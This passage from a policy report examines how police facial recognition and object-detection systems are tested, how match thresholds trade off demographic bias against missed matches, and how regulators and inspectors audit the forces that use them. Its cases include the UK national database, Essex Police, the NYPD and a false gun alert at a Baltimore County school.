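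Police should not expect the same accuracy from a CCTV still. Some of the search images in the test were phone pictures and selfies, but all were in focus and showed the whole face, with the eyes open and about 200 pixels apart. The testers also left out the comparison between two volunteers who were identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but it scored them as highly as it usually scores two pictures of the same person.

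### Volunteers in a crowd

A staged trial also tests the software with movement, weather and bad angles. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the laboratory's 2022 trial for the London and South Wales police forces. Volunteers made 3,988 logged walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff, among crowds of roughly 132,000 people. The trial counted every walk without a correct alert as a false negative.

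The conditions still favoured the software. All five days were bright and sunny, and the National Physical Laboratory used watchlist photographs taken on the same day each volunteer walked, whereas a wanted person's custody photograph may be years old.

Staged trials are expensive, so testers run the recordings through other products, as the laboratory did with Corsight's software. The video showed real crowds, but it was not filmed with the cameras Essex Police uses with that software.

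### Records from everyday use

A force's own records cover real suspects and cameras, and they cost little to collect. They show false positives but not false negatives.

Police forces could estimate how often facial recognition software misses people it should find. For live scanning, they could add some officers' photographs to the watchlist, have those officers walk past the cameras at random times, and count how often the software fails to alert. For retrospective searches, they could take suspects later identified by fingerprints or DNA, check which of them had a photograph in the database at the time, and count how often the software failed to return it. That sample would over-represent crimes that left other evidence, but the images would be ones police had used in real searches.

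### The national database's false positives

The Home Office had reason to suspect bias in the national database's software well before the laboratory tested it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police upgraded the software in 2021, and that Home Office tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches but more false positives for women than for men. The laboratory then measured how much the errors varied by sex and ethnic group.

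| Group | False positives at 0.80 | At 0.85 | At 0.90 | False negatives at 0.80 | At 0.85 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 17.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.9% |
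| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.1% |

At a threshold of 0.80, nearly one in ten searches using a black woman's photograph returned the wrong person. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated these errors for every group, but it created a new disparity, because the software then missed 17% of black men and only 1% of Asian men.

A false positive puts a stranger in the database at risk, as it did Alvi Choudhury. The laboratory estimated the demographics of those strangers, assuming that the people police search for have the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. Based on its arrest figures and a threshold of 0.70, black women would supply about 1% of the search images but 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates. Asian men would supply about 7% of the images and 27% of those candidates, and white men would supply 69% and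 29%.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database. If the extra photographs produced false matches at the same rate as those in the test, the overall false positive rate would rise from 2.7% to about 94% at a threshold of 0.80, and from 0.2% to about 19% at 0.85. These estimates are rough because the test database held equal numbers from six groups, whereas most people arrested are white men, for whom the software seldom errs. Poor images may also get lower similarity scores, even against photographs of strangers.

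The government has not disclosed the threshold police use. Its *Summary* of the tests states that at the operational setting the software finds over 99% of the people in the database, and that "in a limited set of circumstances" it is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieve that rate. If the operational setting was in that range, those circumstances included any search for a black woman.

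### The threshold goes up and comes down

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, responded by raising the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey obtained council documents recording that the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council lowered the threshold.

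Accounts differ on the dates. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the council reversed its decision the month after making it. According to Biometric Update, the police inspectorate dated both the announcement and the reversal to November.

The fall from 56% to 14% includes both matches police wanted and matches they should never have received, because a search for someone who isn't in the database ought to return nothing. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only seven correct matches in every hundred, so many of the missing results may have been wrong. But real suspects in blurred CCTV images may score far lower than volunteers in sharp photographs, in which case police lost many good leads. The council could have tested this on old cases whose culprits it already knew.

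### A year before publication

The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), gave the government's timeline in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament. The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, ministers learned of them that October, and the final report arrived in April 2025. The public learned of the findings on 4 December 2025, when the government published the report alongside a consultation on expanding police use of the technology. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* called the release a "poorly-communicated information dump".

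The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The association of elected police commissioners, the APCC (2025), criticised the use of biased software without adequate safeguards.

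The Home Office has bought a replacement from another supplier, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same police dataset. Over a wide range of thresholds, the software found every volunteer and returned no strangers, for every group, so the scores for the same person and for different people do not overlap on those images. This is much better than Cognitec's result, but a test without errors cannot show where the software fails, and harder images would show more. Only 60 of the volunteers were black women, so by the 3/n rule, counting each woman once, their false positive rate could still be nearly 5%.

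In late 2025 the Home Office expected the new software to be working in 2026. In November 2026 it said that forces could begin using the software from 2027. Until then they search with Cognitec's software, and Big Brother Watch objects that they do so "at biased settings".

### Who should choose the threshold

One chief constable sets the national database's threshold for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it, according to another answer from the minister, Jones. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Home Office has adopted a threshold of 0.64 for live scanning, but that forces can go lower without a judge's approval, as the MP Dawn Butler pointed out in 2024.

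Police have a reasonable claim to choose the match threshold. They know which leads solve cases, and a threshold that suits a shoplifting inquiry may be too strict for a murder inquiry. They also see the effect of a missed match directly, because the case stays open, whereas a wrong match harms a stranger.

Suppose a force is deciding whether to lower the Cognitec threshold from 0.85 to 0.80. Let *M* be the value of finding a suspect the software would otherwise miss, and *W* the harm done by an extra wrong match. If *s* is the share of searches for people who are in the database, Δ*T* the rise in the share of them found and Δ*F* the rise in the false positive rate, lowering the threshold is worthwhile when:

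s × ΔT × M > (1 − s) × ΔF × W

If half of searches are for people in the database, *s* cancels out and the test becomes *M*/*W* > Δ*F*/Δ*T*. For all groups together, lowering the threshold finds 1.6 more people per hundred and adds 2.5 wrong matches per hundred, so finding a suspect has to be worth at least 1.6 times the harm of a wrong match. For black women, it finds 1.4 more people and adds 8.7 wrong matches, so the ratio has to exceed six. For white men, it finds 1.8 more and adds no wrong matches, so the lower threshold is always better.

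The council's best argument for the lower setting is that human review before any arrest reduces *W*. Its documents recorded no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, but Choudhury was arrested two months later. Applying the inequality also requires a judgment about how much harm to innocent black women is acceptable in order to find a suspect, and knowledge of investigations does not qualify a chief constable to make that judgment alone. Separate thresholds for each group would not avoid the problem, since the software would have to sort faces by race and treat equal scores differently.

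Pete Fussey, who observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials, asked whether the software "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The chiefs' documents do not show whether this is true, because they count all leads, not just the correct ones. A body outside the police could have asked for the number of correct leads before agreeing to the reversal. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, concluded that regulators need test results promptly. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (March 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police must keep the new software to settings without significant bias. The question matters because the software's good results apply only at the thresholds the laboratory tested. The Home Office has said the findings will inform the settings, which is weaker than saying they will limit them.

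### Two analyses in Essex

Tests of Essex Police's live facial recognition system show how far the results of a staged trial can differ from those of a laboratory replay. University of Cambridge researchers evaluated the system between January and June 2025, and the force paid actors to walk past its cameras. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that at a threshold of 55, which the force uses, the software recognised 50.7% of people on the watchlist. A later test by the National Physical Laboratory at the same threshold found 89%.

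Differences in cameras, lighting, photographs or software version could explain the gap between the laboratory and street results. A force that relied on the laboratory figure would expect to miss one listed person in nine, but it may miss one in two on the streets of Essex. Essex had reported 60 correct alerts. If the system missed listed people as often as it missed the actors, about 58 more would have walked past unnoticed.

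In the trial with actors, the system was also more likely to recognise men than women, and black participants than those from other groups. This bias differs from the national database's. Few innocent people are wrongly flagged in either group, but black people on the watchlist are more likely to be identified than white people on it, and women on it are more likely to be missed than men.

Essex Police had commissioned two academic studies. One indicated a potential bias in the share of people on the watchlist that the cameras found, and the other found no statistically relevant bias. The force paused its cameras and worked with the supplier on the software. The last deployment on its list is dated 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the data protection regulator, the ICO. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*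 (2026) confirms that the force had stopped before the auditors came. After a further academic assessment and changes to its procedures, Essex Police said it was confident enough to resume.

The force's statement does not explain the disagreement, but the National Physical Laboratory's Corsight figures show how one set of results can support either conclusion. At a setting of 55, the software found 94.3% of black men and 86.5% of white men. The laboratory found no significant difference when it compared all six groups at once. Comparing only these two groups gives a gap of 7.8 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) of about 2.5 points. A gap three times the standard error would normally count as significant.

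That direct comparison uses the pair with the widest gap out of 15 possible pairs, which exaggerates the evidence. More black volunteers also came on the day when the software performed best for everyone, so the location may account for part of the gap. An honest analyst could reach either conclusion, and a force that wanted to restart its cameras could choose the one that suited it. Deciding which groups to compare before seeing the results would limit that choice.

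Pausing was the cautious choice. The force gave up any arrests the cameras would have led to while it investigated a disparity that might not exist. Meanwhile, the national database kept running with a much larger disparity.

### Virginia's 98%

A legal limit would take some of these judgments away from the police. In 2022 Virginia passed a law allowing its police to use only software with a true positive rate of at least 98% in a NIST report, on at least one set of images relevant to the use. The software's performance must also vary only minimally by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender, though the law sets no numerical limit on that variation. Suppliers must provide new NIST results every year to show that they still comply.

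A 98% rule covers only one of the two errors, missing a person who is in the database. At a setting of 0.80, Cognitec's software found 99.0% of people in the database and would satisfy the rule, but it returned a stranger in 9.9% of searches using black women's photographs. At 0.85 it found 97.4% and would fail, even though its overall false positive rate was about one-thirteenth as high. A police force held to the percentage alone would have to choose the more harmful setting. Virginia's clause on minimal variation could prevent that, but a supplier and a regulator could argue for a long time over what it permits.

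The limit also applies to the software, not to the threshold that a police department later chooses, and whether a product meets it depends on the images used. When the laboratory replayed street video, Corsight's software recognised only 95.4% of listed volunteers, even at a threshold of 40. That threshold was so lenient that about one search in ten using a black woman's face returned a stranger from the 180,000-image list. The same product might exceed 98% on mugshots.

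### Limits at the border and in the AI Act

The European Commission's Implementing Decision 2019/329 sets accuracy values for the Entry/Exit System, which since October 2025 has recorded the faces and fingerprints of non-EU visitors on short stays. The values cover both wrong matches and missed matches, and the decision also specifies the quality and resolution of the images.

Limiting both errors prevents an operator from meeting one limit by letting the other error rise. Suppose a rule for the Cognitec software capped false negatives at 3% and false positives at 0.5%, both invented figures. Across all groups combined, the software would pass at a threshold of 0.85 and fail at 0.80 and 0.90. If each group had to meet the caps separately, it would also fail at 0.85, where it returned strangers for 1.2% of black women and missed 4.7% of black men. Police would then have to replace the software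 or stop using it.

Fixed accuracy limits suit border checks because travellers stand still, face the camera and want the system to recognise them, so a laboratory can reproduce those images fairly well. Police cannot control how a suspect appears in footage from, for example, a doorbell camera, where the person may be facing away.

The EU's AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems. Suppliers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. These requirements, like the Act's rules on human oversight, will not apply to face recognition until December 2027. Buyers will then be able to compare the declared figure with their own trials, but the supplier chooses that figure, and a force that finds it too low will have to argue that it is not "appropriate".

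### Should a law contain a number?

A numerical limit gives a court or inspector something to check. Without one, an official can describe nearly any result as acceptable, as the phrase about a limited set of circumstances shows. According to Jones, the Home Office has not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications for live facial recognition either. Jones pointed instead to existing law and police guidance.

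A fixed accuracy limit can become too lenient as software improves. The guidance suggests a limit of one false positive in 1,000, which was demanding for older software. At that rate, the Metropolitan Police's three million scans in a year could have produced about 3,000 false alerts, 300 times the ten they produced.

A threshold chosen for one system can also be wrong for another. In its impact assessment, Essex Police promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. Big Brother Watch pointed out that the figure came from tests of NEC's software, which police in London use, while Essex uses Corsight's, which scores matches on a different scale. A law that set a threshold would have to name the product and version, and a supplier's update could make the threshold meaningless. A limit on the error rate is easier to apply across products, provided the law also fixes the length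 of the watchlist and the kind of image.

PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), a response from an academic project on AI in policing, argues that closed lists in legislation need revising soon after enactment and that broad tests such as necessity and "scientific validity" are preferable. Asress Gikay (2026), of Brunel University, makes the related objection that bans and unworkable standards would stop police from gathering the evidence needed for good regulation. These arguments are persuasive against writing a percentage into an Act of Parliament, but weaker against a code that a regulator can revise each year, because broad tests would have left the police chiefs free to lower the threshold in 2024 and call the result proportionate.

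An official pass can also make officers less careful. In its summary of the November 2026 inspection, Big Brother Watch noted that some officers already treat the software's scores as entirely accurate. Officers who read "98% true positives" may believe that 98% of matches are right. But suppose one search in five is for someone in the database, the software finds 98% of those people, and a fifth of the other searches return a stranger. Then 45% of the matches are wrong. A rule could require the force to print its own rate of wrong matches on each result. An investigator who reads "four in ten of these are wrong" has a reason to look for other evidence.

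The Home Office's planned law would require independent testing for bias by age, gender or race, but the announcement of 4 November gives no accuracy figure. Ministers would write a code of practice in consultation with the planned regulator. Biometric Update reports that Webster has asked who will judge whether each technology works well enough. The code could give that job to the regulator, which would set maximum rates of false matches and missed matches for every group, at the threshold and database size police use. It could also require forces to publish any change of threshold, with their reasons, before making it. Police chiefs could still argue for a lower threshold, but they would have to do so in public.

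## Auditing the forces that use the software

A force can buy accurate software, set a cautious threshold and still arrest the wrong person if an officer searches with a blurred picture or skips the checks that should follow a match. Software tests cannot reveal these mistakes, because the testers choose the photographs, already know who is in them and finish once the software has returned its results. An auditor of a force starts with real searches and tries to find out who made each one and why, which image they used, what the reviewer decided, what the force did next and whether the match was right.

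Laboratory tests could measure how often the national database's software returns strangers when police search with an Asian man's photograph. But only an audit could establish why officers approved the match in Alvi Choudhury's case, and whether anyone tried to find out where he was on the day of the burglary.

### The records an auditor needs

| Question | Record | Problem if the record is missing |
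|---|---|---|
| Who searched? | Officer, unit, date and time | Nobody can trace a search to the person who made it |
| Why? | Case number and a specific reason | A search for an officer's former partner looks like any other |
| With which image? | The original picture and every edited version | A likeness may come from the editing |
| On which system? | Database, software version and threshold | A change of settings can pass for a change in officers' performance |
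| What did the reviewer decide? | All candidates returned, each reviewer's own decision and the reasons | Careful review and automatic approval look the same |
| What followed? | Any stop, arrest, charge or release, and the other evidence | Nobody can connect an arrest to the search behind it |
| Was the match right? | How the case ended, and what settled the person's identity | Nobody can count the wrong matches |

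The last record is the hardest to obtain because many cases end without establishing who the culprit was. Suppose an auditor examines 40 matches and finds that 25 were right, five were wrong and ten remain unresolved. The share of wrong matches is between 12.5% and 37.5%. If the force leaves out the unresolved cases, it will report about 17%.

A search log can also be useless to an auditor if officers don't record specific reasons for their searches. Flock Safety, an American company, runs a national database of vehicles photographed by 120,000 number-plate cameras. New York police never had a contract with the company, but at least two dozen officers used the database through a free trial. Infobae's *Agentes del NYPD utilizaron las cámaras Flock para rastrear vehículos* (2026) reports that two civil rights groups used public records to examine 1,710 of these searches. In nearly 1,000 of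 them, officers gave a vague reason, such as "investigation", or none at all. The department says there is no evidence that officers used the database for non-investigative purposes. That may be true, but an auditor cannot confirm it from the word "investigation" alone.

### What the inspectors found

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its report on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026, a year after the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned it. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. They concluded that the technology can be valuable and proportionate. HMICFRS also argues that it benefits privacy, because forces now have less need to publish suspects' pictures in media appeals.

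The inspectors' criticisms mostly concern problems that a software test would miss. Officers had searched with blurred photographs and with frames containing several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, and the software was still searching them, so each one added a person whom it might wrongly match. A laboratory test would not reveal this problem, because the laboratory assembles its own database.

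Police leaders already require every force to audit 1% of its own retrospective search records. LBC reports, from figures held by the National Police Chiefs' Council, that 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales complied. Two of them audited exactly the required number and ten audited more. Seven forces had appointed no auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the national database, and 22 sent no return or an incomplete one. Some of those 22 may have done the audits without reporting them, but the council cannot tell.

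Even a complete set of returns would not be an error-rate audit, because each force appoints its own auditor. Someone outside the force would have to repeat at least some of the checks.

The inspectors made 16 recommendations, covering national and local governance, national standards, consistency of use, supervision, and training. Biometric Update describes two deadlines. By 30 June 2027:

- police bodies should carry out more data protection impact assessments and review the audit requirements;
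- the chiefs' council should set rules on what forces tell the public;
- the Home Office should consider new legislation and a duty to issue a statutory code of practice;
- the College of Policing, which sets police training standards, should review training for database users and add guidance to investigators' courses;
- every force should have its own policy.

By the end of 2027, the council should decide what data each force must collect on the results of its searches, and the government should set up independent oversight of all police facial recognition. The Home Office should also have a new national system running by then, with mandatory training.

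The inspectorate can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the national database, replied that work was already under way on the areas the inspectors raised, including performance monitoring. The recommendation on data collection matters most for auditing, because an auditor without the results of searches can check only whether officers filled in the form.

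### What a 1% sample can detect

Suppose a force makes 25,000 searches a year and one file in 200 hides a wrongful lead, meaning that police pursued an innocent person because of the match. That is 125 people. An auditor who picks 250 files at random has this chance of finding none of them:

(1 − 1/200)^250 ≈ 0.29

The auditor would therefore report a clean result in nearly three years out of ten, and smaller forces would get one far more often. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* (2025) gives the number of national database searches by several forces in 2023–24, and the table applies the same invented rate to three of those forces.

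| Force | Searches | 1% sample | Wrongful leads at 1 in 200 | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 31,078 | 311 | 155 | 21% |
| Greater Manchester | 5,290 | 53 | 26 | 77% |
| South Wales | 1,727 | 17 | 9 | 92% |

An audit's chance of finding a wrongful lead depends much more on the number of files sampled than on the percentage. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one at this rate, an auditor needs to sample about 600 files in a large force and roughly 500 in South Wales. A fixed percentage produces the smallest samples in the forces with the fewest files, so audits there are the least likely to find a wrongful lead.

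These figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrongful lead. If the files record the search but often leave out what happened afterwards, the auditor might recognise only half. The chance of finding none in 250 files then rises from 29% to 53%.

Finding one wrongful lead in 250 files doesn't narrow the estimate of the total much either, because that result is compatible with anything from about three to about 550 wrongful leads among the 25,000 searches.

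A better method is to start with the searches where a mistake does most harm, such as those that led to an arrest. Suppose there were 2,000 of these, and they included all 125 wrongful leads. One file in 16 would then contain a wrongful lead, and a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 4% of the time. Detroit's 2024 court settlement went further by requiring an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

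An auditor would still need a small random sample of searches that led to no arrest, because arrest files would not show that an officer had looked up a neighbour out of curiosity. The auditor would also have to cover every system a force uses. Metropolitan Police staff search their own database first, so a sample drawn only from national searches would omit the cases they settle using that database.

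### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO completed five audits of police facial recognition in 2025 and 2026, all with the forces' consent. They covered South Wales and Gwent (audited together), Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. Auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. They made 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part.

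A separate audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November 2026, with 11 recommendations on live use and 18 on retrospective use. The auditors marked three of the 18 as urgent. Biometric Update reports that they found the force's data protection officer "detached from the oversight and management" of retrospective searches. They could not confirm that investigators were deleting search images on time, and the force kept no official record of who had completed its training on live cameras. They nevertheless rated both uses "reasonable", the rating most of the other forces received.

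A "reasonable" rating is an opinion about how a force handles personal data. According to the ICO, forces generally had a documented legal basis, used no more data than necessary in live deployments and had procedures for reporting breaches. An error-rate auditor would check a set of matches and count how many were wrong. A force with excellent policies could do well in a data protection audit even if a third of its matches were wrong. Greater Manchester Police received the lower rating of "limited" for its retrospective searches because it had no policy on using the national database and had not defined responsibilities. That rating does not show whether its matches were wrong more often than other forces' matches.

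Error rates fall within the ICO's remit because British data protection law requires police to keep personal data accurate. The auditors told forces to check accuracy regularly, but that leaves the forces to measure their own error rates. Relying on what forces disclose has already failed the ICO once, over the bias in the national database's software.

### New York's review

New York City's police have an inspector general, within the city's Department of Investigation, who can examine the force's internal records. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, complained that police were breaking their own rules on face searches. Its *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) asked the inspector general to investigate and include the results in the next annual audit.

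The inspector general's report came out on 17 November 2026, with 17 recommendations. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* summarises its main findings. The NYPD's Facial Identification Section, which handles searches for detectives, carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. Investigators also examined the Intelligence Division's separate searches from 2024 and 2025. The division's own records marked about a third of these as having had no supervisory review. The inspector general accepted that the department's written rules on supervision were ambiguous, but recommended that a supervisor approve every potential match. Other units had not recorded whether a colleague had checked the match, so nobody could later tell whether the required review had happened.

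Between October 2023 and October 2025, the department's intelligence and counterterrorism bureau also obtained approval for 98 searches by US Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency. The records contain no refusals and little explanation for the approvals. The requests may all have been sound, but the records are not enough to establish whether the approver read them.

In another case, a police investigator asked a fire department official to search for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator using Clearview AI, a commercial service that searches photographs taken from the web. A judge found that this clearly broke police policy. An auditor who examined only the police department's search logs could have missed it, because the fire department official ran the search.

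Investigators also found that the software included a paintbrush tool and let users export photographs to edit elsewhere, both of which go beyond what department policy allows. Officials admitted that some former staff had edited images extensively, but said that current staff do not. A user who paints in a missing eye or jawline is searching partly for features they invented. If the force keeps only the edited picture, a reviewer may mistake a match with the painted jawline for a real resemblance.

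The findings are mostly about procedure, so they don't show how many matches were wrong. A third of the Intelligence Division's matches went unsupervised, but those may have been correct, and supervised matches can be wrong too. Procedural records can still help explain how a mistake happened. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025 over an incident of public lewdness. Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, said police had been looking for a man of 5 feet 6 inches. He spent two days in custody, and prosecutors continued the case after his lawyers offered evidence that he had been elsewhere. The case was later dismissed. If the suspect's height was in the file, an auditor could have found the contradiction in a few minutes.

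The New York Police Department's inspector general can only recommend changes. In 2022 the office urged the department to audit its facial recognition regularly, according to Gothamist's *NYPD lacks transparency in surveillance practices*. The department rejected recommendations of this kind. In 2025 the City Council made regular audits mandatory with Local Law 55, which requires them annually and also requires police to keep both original and altered images.

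### Publishing rules and results

Publication can put pressure on a force without a regulator acting. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act requires police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. The NYPD revised its facial recognition policy in February 2026 and listed the changes in the document. But it named the suppliers and not their products, and the inspector general found that this fell short of the law. Without product names, outsiders can't look up the software's test results. The department itself had no routine for checking new results from NIST, even though a supplier's update can change the error rates.

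A published policy sets out how officers should act, so readers also need figures on what officers did. In Detroit, a civilian Board of Police Commissioners reports on each year's searches. According to Biometric Update, all nine searches in 2025 were for Black men, and they included three murder inquiries and three into aggravated assault. Nine searches are too few to prove bias in whom officers choose to search for, but without the report, people outside the force could not have raised the question.

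Police may object that publishing details of searches could help suspects evade police. This is a good reason to withhold a camera's location or the details of a live investigation, but not last year's number of wrong matches, which would not help suspects do so.

### Disclosure to defendants

Defendants have a stronger motive than any inspector to find an error, but they can look for one only if they know that police used the software. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, who was accused of armed robbery, was entitled to information about the search that had led police to him. New York police had run the search for a New Jersey force. The information included the software's error rates, any changes to the image and the other candidates. The other candidates matter because one of them may be the culprit, and detectives are unlikely to investigate them after arresting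 someone else.

In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose unused material that might reasonably weaken their case or help the defence. A candidate list could qualify, but prosecutors can disclose it only if the police kept it. Big Brother Watch objects that forces do not log their searches.

Disclosure usually comes only after a charge, so it would not have helped Choudhury, whom police released without one. It also doesn't help much when someone pleads guilty before their lawyer has seen the file. Still, the cases that lawyers discover can show that other counts are too low. Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in New York over five years, equal to nearly half of the 15 or so that the American Civil Liberties Union has identified nationwide. One city probably does not account for that large a share of the country's cases.

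### The power to stop a force

Five bodies now share oversight of police facial recognition in Britain. One of them, the Information Commissioner's Office, can already order a force to stop processing data unlawfully. The government plans a new oversight body that could also pause deployments. The Home Office says the new body would take over and expand the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

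Police normally use "deployment" to mean sending out live cameras. Each deployment has a time and a place, so a regulator can easily stop the next one. Retrospective searches can't be cancelled in the same way, and pausing them could cut a force off from the database during murder inquiries. The inspectors want independent oversight of both kinds of use. Parliament could let the new body impose narrower penalties on retrospective searches, such as a higher threshold, a second reviewer or a restriction to serious crimes.

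In the United States, the proposed Facial Recognition Act (H.R. 4695) would require police to get a warrant for most facial recognition searches, log their searches and undergo regular audits. An agency that failed an audit would have to stop using the technology. The bill's sponsor, California congressman Ted Lieu, has introduced versions of it since 2022, but Congress has not passed any.

The EU's AI Act relies more on records. Remote biometric identification systems must automatically log when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which images produced a match and who verified the result. Police must keep these logs for at least six months, which could be too short for a case that takes a year to reach trial. They must also note each retrospective use in the case file and report annually to the regulators, though they can leave sensitive operational details out of the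 reports. The logs need not include images that produced no match, so an auditor could not use them to count missed matches. National regulators can order corrections or have a system withdrawn, and a court can refuse permission for a live deployment before it starts. The rules on logs and on reports of retrospective use do not apply until December 2027.

A regulator with the power to stop a force from using the software needs a rule for when to do so. It might, for example, pause a force's use if an auditor finds three or more wrongful leads among 600 randomly chosen files. If the force's true rate is one wrongful lead in 200 files, this rule would lead to a pause 58% of the time. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would do so only 2% of the time. If the auditor read only 250 files, the same threshold would pause the worse force just 13% of the time. Even with 600 files, the regulator would miss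 the worse force about four times in ten, so it would have to repeat the audit every year or concentrate on searches that led to arrests.

A force with no records would never trigger such a rule. The regulator could close this gap by treating missing records as a reason to pause searches, but based on the returns the inspectors cited, that would have stopped searches in up to 31 of the 43 forces in England and Wales. It would be more practical to announce the rule in advance and give forces until the inspectors' June 2027 deadline to appoint an auditor and send in a complete return.

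## Systems that identify objects

An auditor of face searches can check whether police found the person they were looking for. Software that looks for guns, unattended bags or drones sorts objects into categories instead of matching them to a watchlist, and people can disagree about what belongs in each category. A suitcase may look abandoned because its owner is standing just outside the camera's view. A drone detector has to tell drones from birds, and armed forces have had a similar problem on a larger scale with misclassified aircraft. Number-plate readers are an exception because they compare each plate with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles.

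It is also unclear what total to divide the errors by. A camera that watches a school car park all day does not carry out searches to count, and counting every video frame as a test would make any error rate look tiny. Precision and the number of false alerts per camera per day are still easy to calculate.

### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting for a lift home after football practice. He was holding a bag of crisps when software from Omnilert, which searches the school system's camera feeds for firearms, flagged him as possibly armed. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him.

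Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04pm. By 7:06 three reviewers, two from the school system's safety office and one from the county police, had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23.

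The reviewers checked the alert, as rules on human review require, and caught the software's mistake within two minutes. Armed police came anyway because the principal had not noticed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner, summarising an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, reported that the original alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video, which on a phone could hide the later cancellation message.

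The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which no longer indicated that software had made the identification or that three people had rejected it. According to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, they looked at the picture after searching Allen, and several thought it looked more like a bag than a gun. The police said the officers had responded proportionately to the information they had at the time. That may be fair to the officers, but showing them the picture on the way to the school could have prevented the arrest.

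Omnilert said that its system is designed to pass possible threats to people for review, according to ABC17 News. The simplest protection would be to let only the reviewers call the police. Principals could still receive every alert immediately and lock the doors, which would keep most of the benefit of an early warning if the gun is real. The district already expected administrators to consult its safety office, but nothing in the system stopped the principal from contacting an officer directly.

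The software has sent thousands of alerts since the district bought it in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Suppose there were 3,000 alerts, 30 of which needed police. If someone who can call the police overlooks one cancellation in 1,000, police will go to about three false alarms. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and training staff and police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the school system had trained its administrators before switching the software on, because the school system had no attendance logs.

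The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race. This reasoning is weak because face-matching software is not instructed to consider race either, yet laboratory tests of the UK's national database found large racial differences in its errors. An auditor could check for bias by sorting the saved alert images by the skin colour of the person shown and comparing the proportions with those among people who use the schools. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the police if the pupils had been white, which a test of the software could not answer.

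It is also unclear what the software reacted to. The company blamed the lighting on the bag, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand.

The AI Incident Database lists another reported false gun alert in November 2025, at Parkville High. Missed guns are harder to count, since a school may learn of one only after a shooting. The school safety group Safe Schools for Alex describes a district that spent more than $1 million on an AI system that failed to detect the gun in a shooting. Schools could measure how often a system misses guns by having staff carry replicas past the cameras when the buildings are empty.

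### New York's subway scanners

In summer 2024, New York police tested Evolv's portable weapon scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. According to police figures reported by CBS News, 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns.

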